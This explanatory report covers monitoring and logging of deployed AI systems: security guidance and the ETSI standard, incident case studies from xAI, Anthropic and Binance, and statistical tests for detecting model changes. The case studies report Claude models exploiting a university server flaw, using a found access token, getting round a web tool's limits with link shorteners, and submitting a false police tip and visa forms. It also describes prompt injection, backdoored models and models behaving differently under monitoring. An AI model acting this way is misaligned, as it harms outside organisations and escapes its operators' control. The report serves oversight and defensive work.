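# Monitoring AI systems for intrusions, and logging their use within data protection rules

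## What are operators of AI systems asked to monitor and log?

Monitoring an AI system means measuring how it behaves once people are using it. Logging means keeping a time-ordered record of events in the system. Companies and public bodies did both for ordinary software long before they used AI, mainly to notice intrusions (unauthorised access or changes to a system) and to work out afterwards what an intruder had done. Since 2023, security agencies have asked operators of AI systems to do the same. This is harder with AI because a model's behaviour is difficult to check from outside, and because the most informative record of its use, the text that people type into it, is often private. Monitoring and logging apply to language models that serve many users and to older prediction systems, such as fraud detectors, for which engineers first devised many of the methods.

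### The path of a request

Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, gives the example of a hospital that uses a company's language model to build a chatbot for general health advice and appointments. The company is the provider, the organisation that develops a model or AI system and offers it to others. The hospital is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own service. Each is the operator of the parts of the system it runs.

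When a patient types a question, the chatbot application receives it first. The application has a record of the patient's login, the session and the time. It adds the system prompt, the hospital's standing instructions to the model (never to suggest a dose, for instance), and usually the earlier turns of the conversation. The resulting text, called the prompt, goes to the model with settings such as the model version and the maximum length of the answer. Together, the prompt and settings make up one inference request, a single call to the model.

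The request next reaches a gateway, a server that checks credentials and limits how many requests an account can send. The gateway forwards the requests it accepts to the endpoint, the network address of the provider's model. Every request passes through the gateway, so it is an obvious place to keep a log. In its guide to AI security, the European standards organisation ETSI (2025) advises a fraud detection company to log each request there, and gives similar advice to companies that sell access to a language model.

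A model server behind the endpoint runs the model. The server's operator can see the full prompt, the exact version of the model and the answer. Unlike the hospital, the operator can also inspect the model's internal states, which are the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer.

The model often has to use a tool before it can answer. To offer an appointment, for example, it returns a request to query the booking system. The application runs the query and sends the result back to the model in a second inference request. One question from a patient can therefore produce several inference requests, plus an entry in the booking system's own log, where the caller may appear only as "chatbot". Unless every part of the system records a shared identifier, an investigator has to match these entries by timestamp.

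Each of these logs can hold content (the text of prompts and outputs), metadata (everything else, such as time, account, model version and length), or both. The patient's question is personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. So is an account number if it can be traced to the patient. The hospital is the controller in data protection law because it decides why and how to use these data. A provider that handles the data only on the hospital's behalf is a processor.

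### From the 2023 guidelines to a European standard

Agencies from eighteen countries endorse *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in November 2023. The guidelines make two requests of anyone who runs an AI system.

The agencies want the operator to measure the model's outputs and performance closely enough to observe "sudden and gradual changes in behaviour affecting security". The operator should be able to account for both intrusions and natural drift, which is an unintended change over time in a system's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. For example, a flu season might fill the hospital's chatbot with questions about fever.

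The agencies ask operators to monitor and log inputs to the system, meaning inference requests, queries or prompts, "in line with privacy and data protection requirements". The logs should support compliance, audits, investigations, and repair after a compromise or misuse. Operators could also actively look for inputs unlike those the system was built to handle, and for inputs crafted to make it fail.

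An earlier passage in the same guidelines lists logs, along with models and prompts, among the assets an operator has to protect, because access to them can help an attacker. NCSC and CISA tell operators to treat logs as sensitive data and to protect their confidentiality, integrity and availability. The agencies do not specify which fields a log of inputs should contain or how long to keep it.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) built on the guidelines, and the government took the code to ETSI as the basis for an international standard. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. Principle 12 of this standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), restates the requests on monitoring and logging in four provisions. ETSI addresses them to "developers",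 who create or adapt a model or system, and to "system operators", who deploy or maintain one in their own infrastructure. In the terms of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, developers can be providers and system operators can be deployers.

| Provision | Whom it addresses | Verb | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4.2-1 | System operators | shall | Log system and user actions, for compliance, investigation of incidents and repair of vulnerabilities |
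| 5.4.2-2 | System operators | should | Analyse the logs for undesired outputs, anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour over time |
| 5.4.2-3 | System operators and developers | should | Monitor internal states where this could help against security threats or support later analysis |
| 5.4.2-4 | System operators and developers | should | Watch performance over time for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security |

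The ETSI standard takes these verbs from the UK code, where "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An operator could therefore meet every requirement of Principle 12 without anyone reading its logs. Principle 12 places no requirements on developers, although a company that both creates and deploys a model also counts as a system operator. Elsewhere, the standard requires developers to keep an audit trail covering the operation and life cycle of models, datasets and prompts.

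ETSI also changed what operators are asked to log. NCSC and CISA named prompts among the things to log, but ETSI's provision covers "system and user actions", which an operator could log without storing any text that users typed. The provision also drops the condition about privacy; ETSI instead reminds all parties, in a general clause, that they can have data protection obligations. ETSI's companion guide is more specific. It recommends that the operator of a chatbot log timestamps, session identifiers and response times, and avoid storing full prompts or responses unless they are anonymised or explicitly necessary for troubleshooting. For a fraud detector, it suggests logging access attempts, predictions and flagged transactions. It advises companies that offer a language model to others to log fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), deployments and usage metadata.

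### What legal force the documents have

Neither document is law. NCSC and CISA offer their guidelines "as is" and disclaim liability for any harm from their use. The other document is a standard, which the European Union's regulation on standardisation (European Union, 2024) defines as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". The word "shall" binds operators that claim conformity or have promised it in a contract. Contracts may matter a good deal in practice, since ETSI recommends that organisations ensure their outside providers follow the standard.

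The standard also has a deadline of 30 September 2026 for the bodies that issue national standards. By that date they had to make their standards reflect the European text and withdraw any that conflicted with it. The deadline creates no duty for a hospital.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the European standards organisations develop harmonised standards at the Commission's request, to turn legal requirements into technical specifications. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a system developed in accordance with such a standard is legally presumed to conform with the Act if the standard has appeared in the Union's Official Journal. The foreword to EN 304 223 mentions no request from the Commission, so an operator should not assume that following it shows compliance with any part of the AI Act. The Act has its own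 logging duties, and a separate draft standard, *prEN 18229-1*, contains a chapter on record-keeping.

### Why ordinary intrusion detection is not enough

Conventional signs of intrusion, such as a login from an unusual place, an altered file or a burst of traffic, still matter for AI systems. NCSC's *Machine learning principles* note that many attacks on models depend on repeated queries, often sent much faster than a typical user's. Attackers use such queries to recover training data, for example, and a gateway that counts requests per account has a fair chance of detecting them.

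A compromised model is harder to notice. NCSC describes poisoning attacks, in which someone introduces malicious data into a model's training so that it fails on a specific input or contains a backdoor for later use. The model may answer normally on all other inputs. If it gives a bad answer to one request in 100,000, an operator who checks 1,000 answers at random has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a bad one, and would need to check roughly 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Average quality scores would barely change. NCSC also warns that operators cannot rely on a model to identify a spike in its own error rate.

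NCSC and CISA ask providers to compute and share cryptographic hashes of model files as soon as training ends. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, so it exposes later tampering. It can't reveal poisoning that happened during training. The hospital can't check the hash because it has access only to an endpoint, not the model file.

The opposite mistake is to take a harmless update for an attack. A retrained model may give quite different results, particularly at the edges of what the old one could do, so NCSC advises treating it as a new model. A reworded system prompt can also change behaviour. The hospital may notice only that answers differ from last week's, and be unable to tell a provider's update from an intruder's tampering. A record of changes would often show which it was, but ETSI only recommends that developers log changes to system prompts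 and configuration, and leaves it open whether they share that log with system operators.

Sotiropoulos is arguably too relaxed about drift detection. The guide proposes none for the chatbot because user prompts do not train the model. This reasoning addresses changes that users could cause through training but overlooks the provider, which can replace the model at any time. The guide does suggest sending an alert when failed queries pass a threshold and tracking how often conversations need a human. Those measures would probably catch a large change in behaviour, but they are unlikely to catch a backdoor that is triggered once in 100,000 requests.

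### What monitoring still lacks

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the difficulties that practitioners report. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The most basic gap it identifies is a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Workshop participants were often unsure what to measure, and some did not know what the plan was after a monitor flagged an anomaly.

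Two other gaps make it harder for operators to observe sudden and gradual changes, as they are asked to do. They lack established baselines for normal performance and thresholds for how far a system may depart from those baselines before someone steps in. They also lack ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers to compare with a model's outputs. In live use, these answers tend to be late, expensive or unavailable. For example, a bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, but a hospital may never learn whether a piece of general advice was right.

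Rao and colleagues list further obstacles in the systems themselves. A model can give different answers to the same input, so one changed answer proves little. Logs are scattered across distributed infrastructure, and outsiders can directly see little of a model's components or reasoning. Some models may behave differently when they detect monitoring. Privacy is also a barrier. One of the papers reviewed warns that timestamps and details of activity could help a third party identify a user even when names are left out.

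The NIST report is evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails or how many intrusions it misses. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, months before ETSI adopted EN 304 223, which provides part of what participants wanted by setting out who should log and who should monitor. But the standard gives no figure for how large a change has to be before anyone acts on it.

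### Evidence and privacy in one case

Suppose the hospital's chatbot can read web pages and send emails, and one page contains hidden text instructing the model to send a patient's details to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that a model reads and meant to make it act against its operator or user. If the hospital has logged only metadata, as ETSI's guide advises, it can find the session and the time in the log, but not the planted instruction or what the model disclosed. It may therefore be unable to tell the patient what the stranger now knows. The guide makes an exception for text that is necessary for troubleshooting, but this helps little here because the hospital learns which conversations it needed only after the attack. If it had stored every prompt and response in full, it could probably find the instruction and the disclosed details quickly.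 But it would also hold the symptoms, pregnancies and prescriptions that thousands of other patients had typed into the chatbot, in a single store that an intruder could copy.

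## How have intrusions and faults in deployed AI systems come to light?

Most of what the public knows about faults and intrusions in AI systems comes from the companies that ran them. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, explained three episodes in 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published accounts, with dates, of server faults, product changes that made answers worse, and models that acted on other people's websites. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance has described how thieves took over one of its AI tools. The time between a change and its discovery ranged from hours to months.

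### Three changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok publicly replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025, users who got Grok to reveal its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had added the instruction without approval and that the company had removed it.

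On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about unrelated things, such as baseball. Users noticed the same day. In a statement on X the next day, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and edited the prompt to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to handle incidents that its automated systems missed.

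xAI attributed the July episode to its own update rather than to a rogue employee. The update, released late on 7 July, added instructions to Grok's prompt, including ones to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. Grok went on to praise Hitler, and xAI removed the instructions after about 16 hours.

An alert on any prompt edit without a matching approval would have exposed the May change within minutes. It would not have helped in July, when the company itself released the change, but testing the new instructions on hostile posts might have. xAI's promise to publish its prompts helps outsiders only if the published prompts are the ones in use. Grok's users could also compare its replies to different people, which most users of AI systems cannot do, such as hospital patients who see only their own conversations.

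### Faults in Claude's servers

In August 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse, at different rates on different hardware, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic released that September.

The longest fault was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer prompts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to get the same server for follow-up questions. As a result, some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

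A misconfiguration on 25 August affected servers that use Google's TPU chips. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the misconfiguration on 2 September.

The remaining fault affected how the servers pick each token, a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server chooses among the likelier ones. To save time, Anthropic's servers used an approximate method to find the likeliest tokens. A bug in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in late August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem, and after that the same prompt could succeed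 on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September, after noticing user complaints that fitted the bug.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not at first connect the increase with that day's traffic change. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the routing error began, Anthropic reported on its public status page that engineers had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

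Anthropic's evaluations, the sets of test tasks it uses to check its models, did not pick up the decline. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another may be that a fault in 0.8 per cent of requests can lower an average score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every affected answer is worthless. Yet if such a fault struck at random, about 30 per cent of people who each sent 45 requests would meet it at least once. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, though that error did not strike at random and its rate rose over time. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users, where test requests can be misrouted like users' requests.

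Privacy controls also slowed the investigation. They limit when Anthropic's engineers can look at conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. This is some of the best evidence that protecting users' text makes faults harder to find. But Anthropic calls its reliance on noisy evaluations the more fundamental problem, and an engineer could probably have found the routing error without reading any conversations, from a log of each prompt's length and the type of server that answered it. A simple program could have counted Thai characters in replies to English prompts as the replies went out, and stored only the count.

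### Three changes to Claude Code

About six months later, users of Claude Code began to report that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes the decline to three changes in the product. The servers behind Anthropic's programming interface were working normally.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It explained the change in a message inside the product, but users disliked the result, and the company restored the higher setting on 7 April.

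On 26 March, Anthropic made a change meant to save money by deleting Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug caused the program to delete old reasoning again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

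After several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt on 16 April that told the model to keep its answers short. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

Users again noticed the faults before testing revealed them, even though Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations after the 2025 faults. This doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its promise, since the earlier faults were in the servers and the new ones were in a product built on top of them. The sessions that lost old reasoning left a trace in metadata. Each time the program deleted that reasoning, the system could no longer reuse its stored copy of the conversation and had to process more text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users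 separately complained that they were hitting their usage limits too soon. A chart of how often the system failed to reuse a stored copy, with a separate line for resumed sessions, might have helped engineers find the bug well before 10 April.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and has built tools that make those changes easier to review and audit.

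### Models on other people's websites

In all of these cases, somebody received the bad answers and could complain. That was mostly not true of the actions described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The models were doing test tasks or working inside the company rather than serving customers, but they had access to the live web, as many deployed systems do. Anthropic sorts the actions into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing a token or fee requirement to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool.

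A Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, describes incidents that occurred during evaluations of Claude models. In one, Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's public tool for a scientific analysis. When the tool returned errors, the model extracted code from the university's server and then exploited a flaw to run its calculation there. In another, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to query the server directly.

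The false police tip has the clearest dates. On 18 July 2026, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

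Two organisations therefore had a record of the tip all along, but neither knew that a model had sent it. Anthropic had begun reviewing transcripts, the full records of its test runs, in July (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Reviewers started with cybersecurity tests and the most severe incidents, and only later looked for lesser ones. A White House task force stated that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). If the tip was among them, it went unnoticed for about ten weeks, and the police found out a week or two after Anthropic did.

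Curi and colleagues also report that a model under test submitted 20 visa applications through a public form of the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and learned of them from Anthropic on 8 October, at least four months after the first. An alert for any form a test run submitted to an outside website would probably have caught both the tip and the applications on the day they were sent. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools work reliably. Rijo notes that the tools blocked every case in Anthropic's report, but this is little evidence that they would block a kind of action nobody has yet described.

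An earlier set of incidents shows that a search can miss cases. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had left out some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. In August, staff came across these transcripts while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

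Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic could search so widely partly because the transcripts came largely from its own tests and training environments. The controls that delayed its engineers in 2025 might well have hindered a similar search of customers' conversations.

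### The AI tool inside Binance

In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. This is the only case here in which an outside attacker took over an AI system. Press reports on Binance's investigation describe months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told *The Jerusalem Post* that the tool was Binance's own and was the only new element in the attack, since the other steps needed no AI.

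It is unclear how long the thieves controlled the tool before they used it, so the case adds little to a comparison of delays. But it shows why an operator needs to know whom an AI tool is acting for. If other systems record only the tool's name, as the hospital's booking system might record only "chatbot", a thief's commands look the same as an employee's. Binance would have had a better chance of noticing the thieves if a log had tied each of the tool's actions to the person and the request behind it.

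### How the delays compare

The delays in the table run from the start of each problem to the event named in the cell. The last column is an untested judgement about what would probably have helped.

| Case | What changed | Began | Who noticed | Delay | What might have shown it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Employee's edit to the system prompt | Unclear | Users | Unclear | Alert on edits without approval |
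| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorised edit to the system prompt | 14 May | Users | Less than a day to discovery | Alert on edits without approval |
| Grok, July 2025 | Update with new instructions | 7 July | Users and xAI | 16 hours to removal | Trial on hostile posts |
| Claude, wrong servers | Routing error | 5 August 2025 | Users | 30 days to fix | Prompt length logged beside server type |
| Claude, stray characters | Server misconfiguration | 25 August 2025 | Anthropic, after user complaints | 8 days to fix | Count of unexpected characters |
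| Claude, wrong tokens | Removal of a workaround | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Anthropic, after user complaints | 9 to 18 days to fix, depending on the model | Same prompts repeated on each type of chip |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | Lower default setting | 4 March 2026 | Users | 34 days to reversal | User ratings compared by setting |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Bug in a cost-saving change | 26 March 2026 | Users | 15 days to fix | Rate of failed reuse in resumed sessions |
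| Claude Code, short answers | New line in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | Anthropic, after user complaints | 4 days to reversal | Wider evaluations before release |
| False police tip | Model submitted a form | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic | 81 days until the police heard | Alert on forms sent to outside sites |
| Visa applications | Model submitted forms | May 2026 | Anthropic | At least 4 months until the department heard | Alert on forms sent to outside sites |
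| Unauthorised access in a cybersecurity test | Test had internet access by mistake | January 2026 | Anthropic | About 7 months to discovery | Alert on traffic to public addresses |
| Binance | Thieves hijacked an AI tool | Unclear | Binance's investigation | Unclear | Log linking each action to a person |

The quickest discoveries were of offensive public replies, and the slowest were of actions that no user was watching. Severity doesn't explain this order. User complaints are a good way to find faults in a chatbot, though a slow one when the fault is subtle. They are nearly useless for a model that works through tasks on its own, so its operator has to read the records or have a program read them. Sometimes the owner of an affected website reports the problem. The operator of da.gd, a link-shortening service that Claude models had used, contacted Anthropic, although Park notes that the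 company had already found the behaviour.

### Telling an edit from a fault

The May change to Grok and the April change to Claude Code both added instructions to a system prompt, which changed the answers. An unnamed person had evaded review to make the Grok change, while a team had tested the Claude Code change for weeks. Users could not have told from the answers which change was authorized. Thai characters in an English reply look, if anything, more like tampering than a short answer does, but a misconfigured server produced them.

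Some people suspect a third explanation, that the company made its model worse on purpose. Anthropic evidently had this in mind in 2025, when it wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. xAI and Anthropic could check their own records of changes to see which explanation was right, but outsiders had to rely on what the companies told them, as the hospital would with its provider.

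### Which cases become public

Published cases are a biased sample because operators can only report problems they have noticed. None of the cases in the table involves a model poisoned with a hidden trigger. Such attacks may be rare, or they may succeed without being detected.

The operator must then decide to write about it. Nine of the thirteen rows concern Anthropic, probably more because the company publishes a lot than because its systems fail often. Even Anthropic said in 2025 that it was sharing more technical detail than usual because the faults were complex and wide in scope. Operators seldom publish accounts of faults that an automated monitor catches within ten minutes, so the table may exaggerate how often users notice first.

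The cases also cannot show how often incidents occur. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs in which a model misbehaved. More cases may become public now that the White House task force has told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. But Curi and colleagues observe that the task force's statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to do so. Companies also cannot disclose incidents they have not found.

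## How can a sudden change in a model's behaviour be detected?

An operator that holds a model's files can check directly whether anyone has altered them. One that only calls someone else's endpoint has to judge from the model's answers, which can vary even when the model hasn't changed. Researchers have developed statistical tests for this problem, and the cheapest of them cost a few dollars a year or less per endpoint.

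### Hashes of models and prompts

The simplest check uses hashes, the short fingerprints that NCSC and CISA ask providers to compute for model files. When a team approves a release, it can hash the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the system prompt and the configuration files. It should store these hashes where the people who edit the files cannot change them. A program then recomputes the hashes whenever a server loads the model, and every few minutes after that. Changing one character of a system prompt produces a different hash, so the program can raise an alert on an unapproved edit like the one to Grok's prompt in May 2025.

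A matching hash shows only that the hashed files are the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a hosted AI service assembles its configuration at the time of each request. Besides weights and system prompts, this configuration includes document retrieval, misuse filters, sampling settings, hardware and serving software. The 2025 faults in Claude's servers were in routing, server settings and a compiler, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout.

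A customer can't hash files on a provider's servers, but the provider can send an identifier with each answer. OpenAI has done this with a field called "system_fingerprint", which its documentation says identifies the configuration behind a request. Ristea and Mavroudis tested the field between 11 March and 10 May 2026 by sending one fixed prompt to each of six model names in runs of 100 requests. Across 69,600 answers, the name "gpt-4.1" returned 223 different fingerprints. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o that developers treat as fixed, returned 37, and the most common of these appeared in only 18.8 per cent of answers. A hospital that raised an alarm at every new value would have had dozens of alarms in two months and no way to tell which ones mattered. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

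Ristea and Mavroudis see more promise in attestation. The provider would run the model in a sealed part of a processor, which signs a statement of exactly what software and weights it has loaded. Any change to the software or weights would alter the statement, even if the provider wanted to hide the change. But attestation needs the provider's cooperation, suitable hardware and a system for managing keys that AI services don't yet have.

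### Two sets of answers

Suppose the hospital saved some of the chatbot's answers last week and collects more today. It can use a two-sample test to check whether both sets came from the same model. The test starts by assuming that the distribution of answers last week, P, is the same as the distribution today, Q. It computes a number that grows with the difference between the two sets, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a number at least that large. The tester chooses a false alarm rate, often 5 per cent. The test's power is the share of real changes it detects at that rate.

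*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this formulation to language models. It also covers comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy of the model, which is possible when the developer has published the weights.

The hospital needs a test because it can't just check whether two answers match. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the server picks each token partly at random. Tokens with higher scores from the model are more likely to be picked, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the server should always pick the token with the highest score.

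Even then, answers vary because computers round numbers. A machine that keeps three significant figures gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The order of addition therefore affects the result. A model server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how it splits up long sums. Willison (2025) quotes a paper from the company Thinking Machines Lab that calls varying load, and hence batch size, the primary reason that nearly all endpoints give inconsistent answers.

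These rounding differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal scores. Each token affects the ones after it, so the rest of the answer may also change. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. Engineers can remove much of this variation with code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes such a mode in SGLang, a program for serving models. On a fixed type of chip, an operator could then check that answers match exactly. Large services use several types of chip and change their software often, so most outside testers still need statistical tests.

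### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues compare complete answers. Their main experiments use 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collect an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, up to 50 tokens long. To measure how alike two answers are, they count the positions at which both have the same token. They call this count a Hamming kernel and write it as k. The test then computes the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

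MMD = average k within the old answers + average k within the new answers − 2 × average k between old and new

Suppose two old answers to a prompt agree at 12 positions on average, two new ones also agree at 12, and an old and a new one agree at only 9. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model has not changed, all three averages should be about the same and the MMD close to zero. To find out whether 6 is large, the tester can repeatedly split all the answers at random into two groups and recompute the MMD. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give 6 or more, the test reports a change.

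This test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against models that Gao and colleagues had watermarked or quantised. Quantising means storing the weights with fewer digits, which saves money and can make answers worse. The test also detected fine-tuning on subjects unrelated to the prompts. After a model was fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time. An outsider may therefore be able to detect tampering without having to guess its purpose.

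*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the test rarely detected quantised versions of smaller models. Its power stayed below 20 per cent and was usually near 5 per cent, which is no better than chance at a 5 per cent false alarm rate. The paper also found large statistical distances between the outputs of genuine copies of the same model running on different software. A customer who compares an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones avoids some of this problem because both samples come from the same provider, but a harmless software upgrade could still set off the alarm.

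### Tracking log probabilities

Sampling text discards most of what the model computed. A tester needs thousands of samples to notice a token's probability rising from 50 to 52 per cent, but would see the change at once if the endpoint reported the probability. Some endpoints report the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually for 5 to 20 tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) base a test on these values in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

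The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in return, and records the log probabilities. These fluctuate with the rounding, so the tester repeats the request, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the values for each token. Later the tester does the same again. The statistic S is the average absolute difference between the old and new means:

S = (|old mean − new mean| for each token, summed) ÷ number of tokens

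If the means for three tokens were −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 and are now −0.54, −1.12 and −3.06, the differences are 0.04, 0.08 and 0.06, and S is 0.06. A permutation test, which Gao and colleagues also use, then shows whether 0.06 is unusual. The tester pools the 20 answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recomputes S. If S reaches 0.06 in only 2 of 1,000 splits, the model has probably changed. When a token is missing from one answer's list, the method fills in the lowest value on that list, because the true value cannot be higher.

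Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change such tests can detect. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, 290 versions in total. They altered the models by fine-tuning them on between 1 and 512 conversations, deleting some of their weights, or adding random noise to the weights.

The results are given as AUC, the area under a curve. Each test produces a score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more changed models but also flags more unchanged ones. The curve plots the share of changed models caught against the false alarm rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen changed model scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing would get an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would get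 1.

Log probability tracking scored 0.915, Model Equality Testing 0.670, and a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions 0.878. The intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the questions may be nearly as accurate overall. But they would cost $332 a year for each endpoint, compared with about $0.14 for log probability tracking. Only log probability tracking could reliably detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods were poor at detecting small changes made with LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

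A high AUC doesn't guarantee few false alarms in practice. An operator who tests every hour runs 8,760 tests a year, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean about 88 false alarms. TinyChange also leaves out edited system prompts, which caused all three Grok episodes.

### Inputs on the border between two answers

Most endpoints do not report log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, B3IT, that gets nearly as much information from the tokens alone. It uses prompts, called border inputs, for which the top two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely.

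Temperature explains why a tie is so sensitive. If two tokens have scores z₁ and z₂ and the temperature is T, the ratio of their probabilities is

p₁ ÷ p₂ = e^((z₁ − z₂) ÷ T)

When the scores are equal, the ratio is 1 at any temperature, and each token comes up half the time. Suppose someone alters the model and z₁ rises by 0.05. At a temperature of 0.01, the ratio becomes e⁵, about 148, and the server picks the first token more than 99 per cent of the time. With an ordinary prompt, where the leading token is ahead by 2, the same alteration would have no visible effect. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, for small changes, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls towards zero if the top tokens are tied, and vanishes if one token leads.

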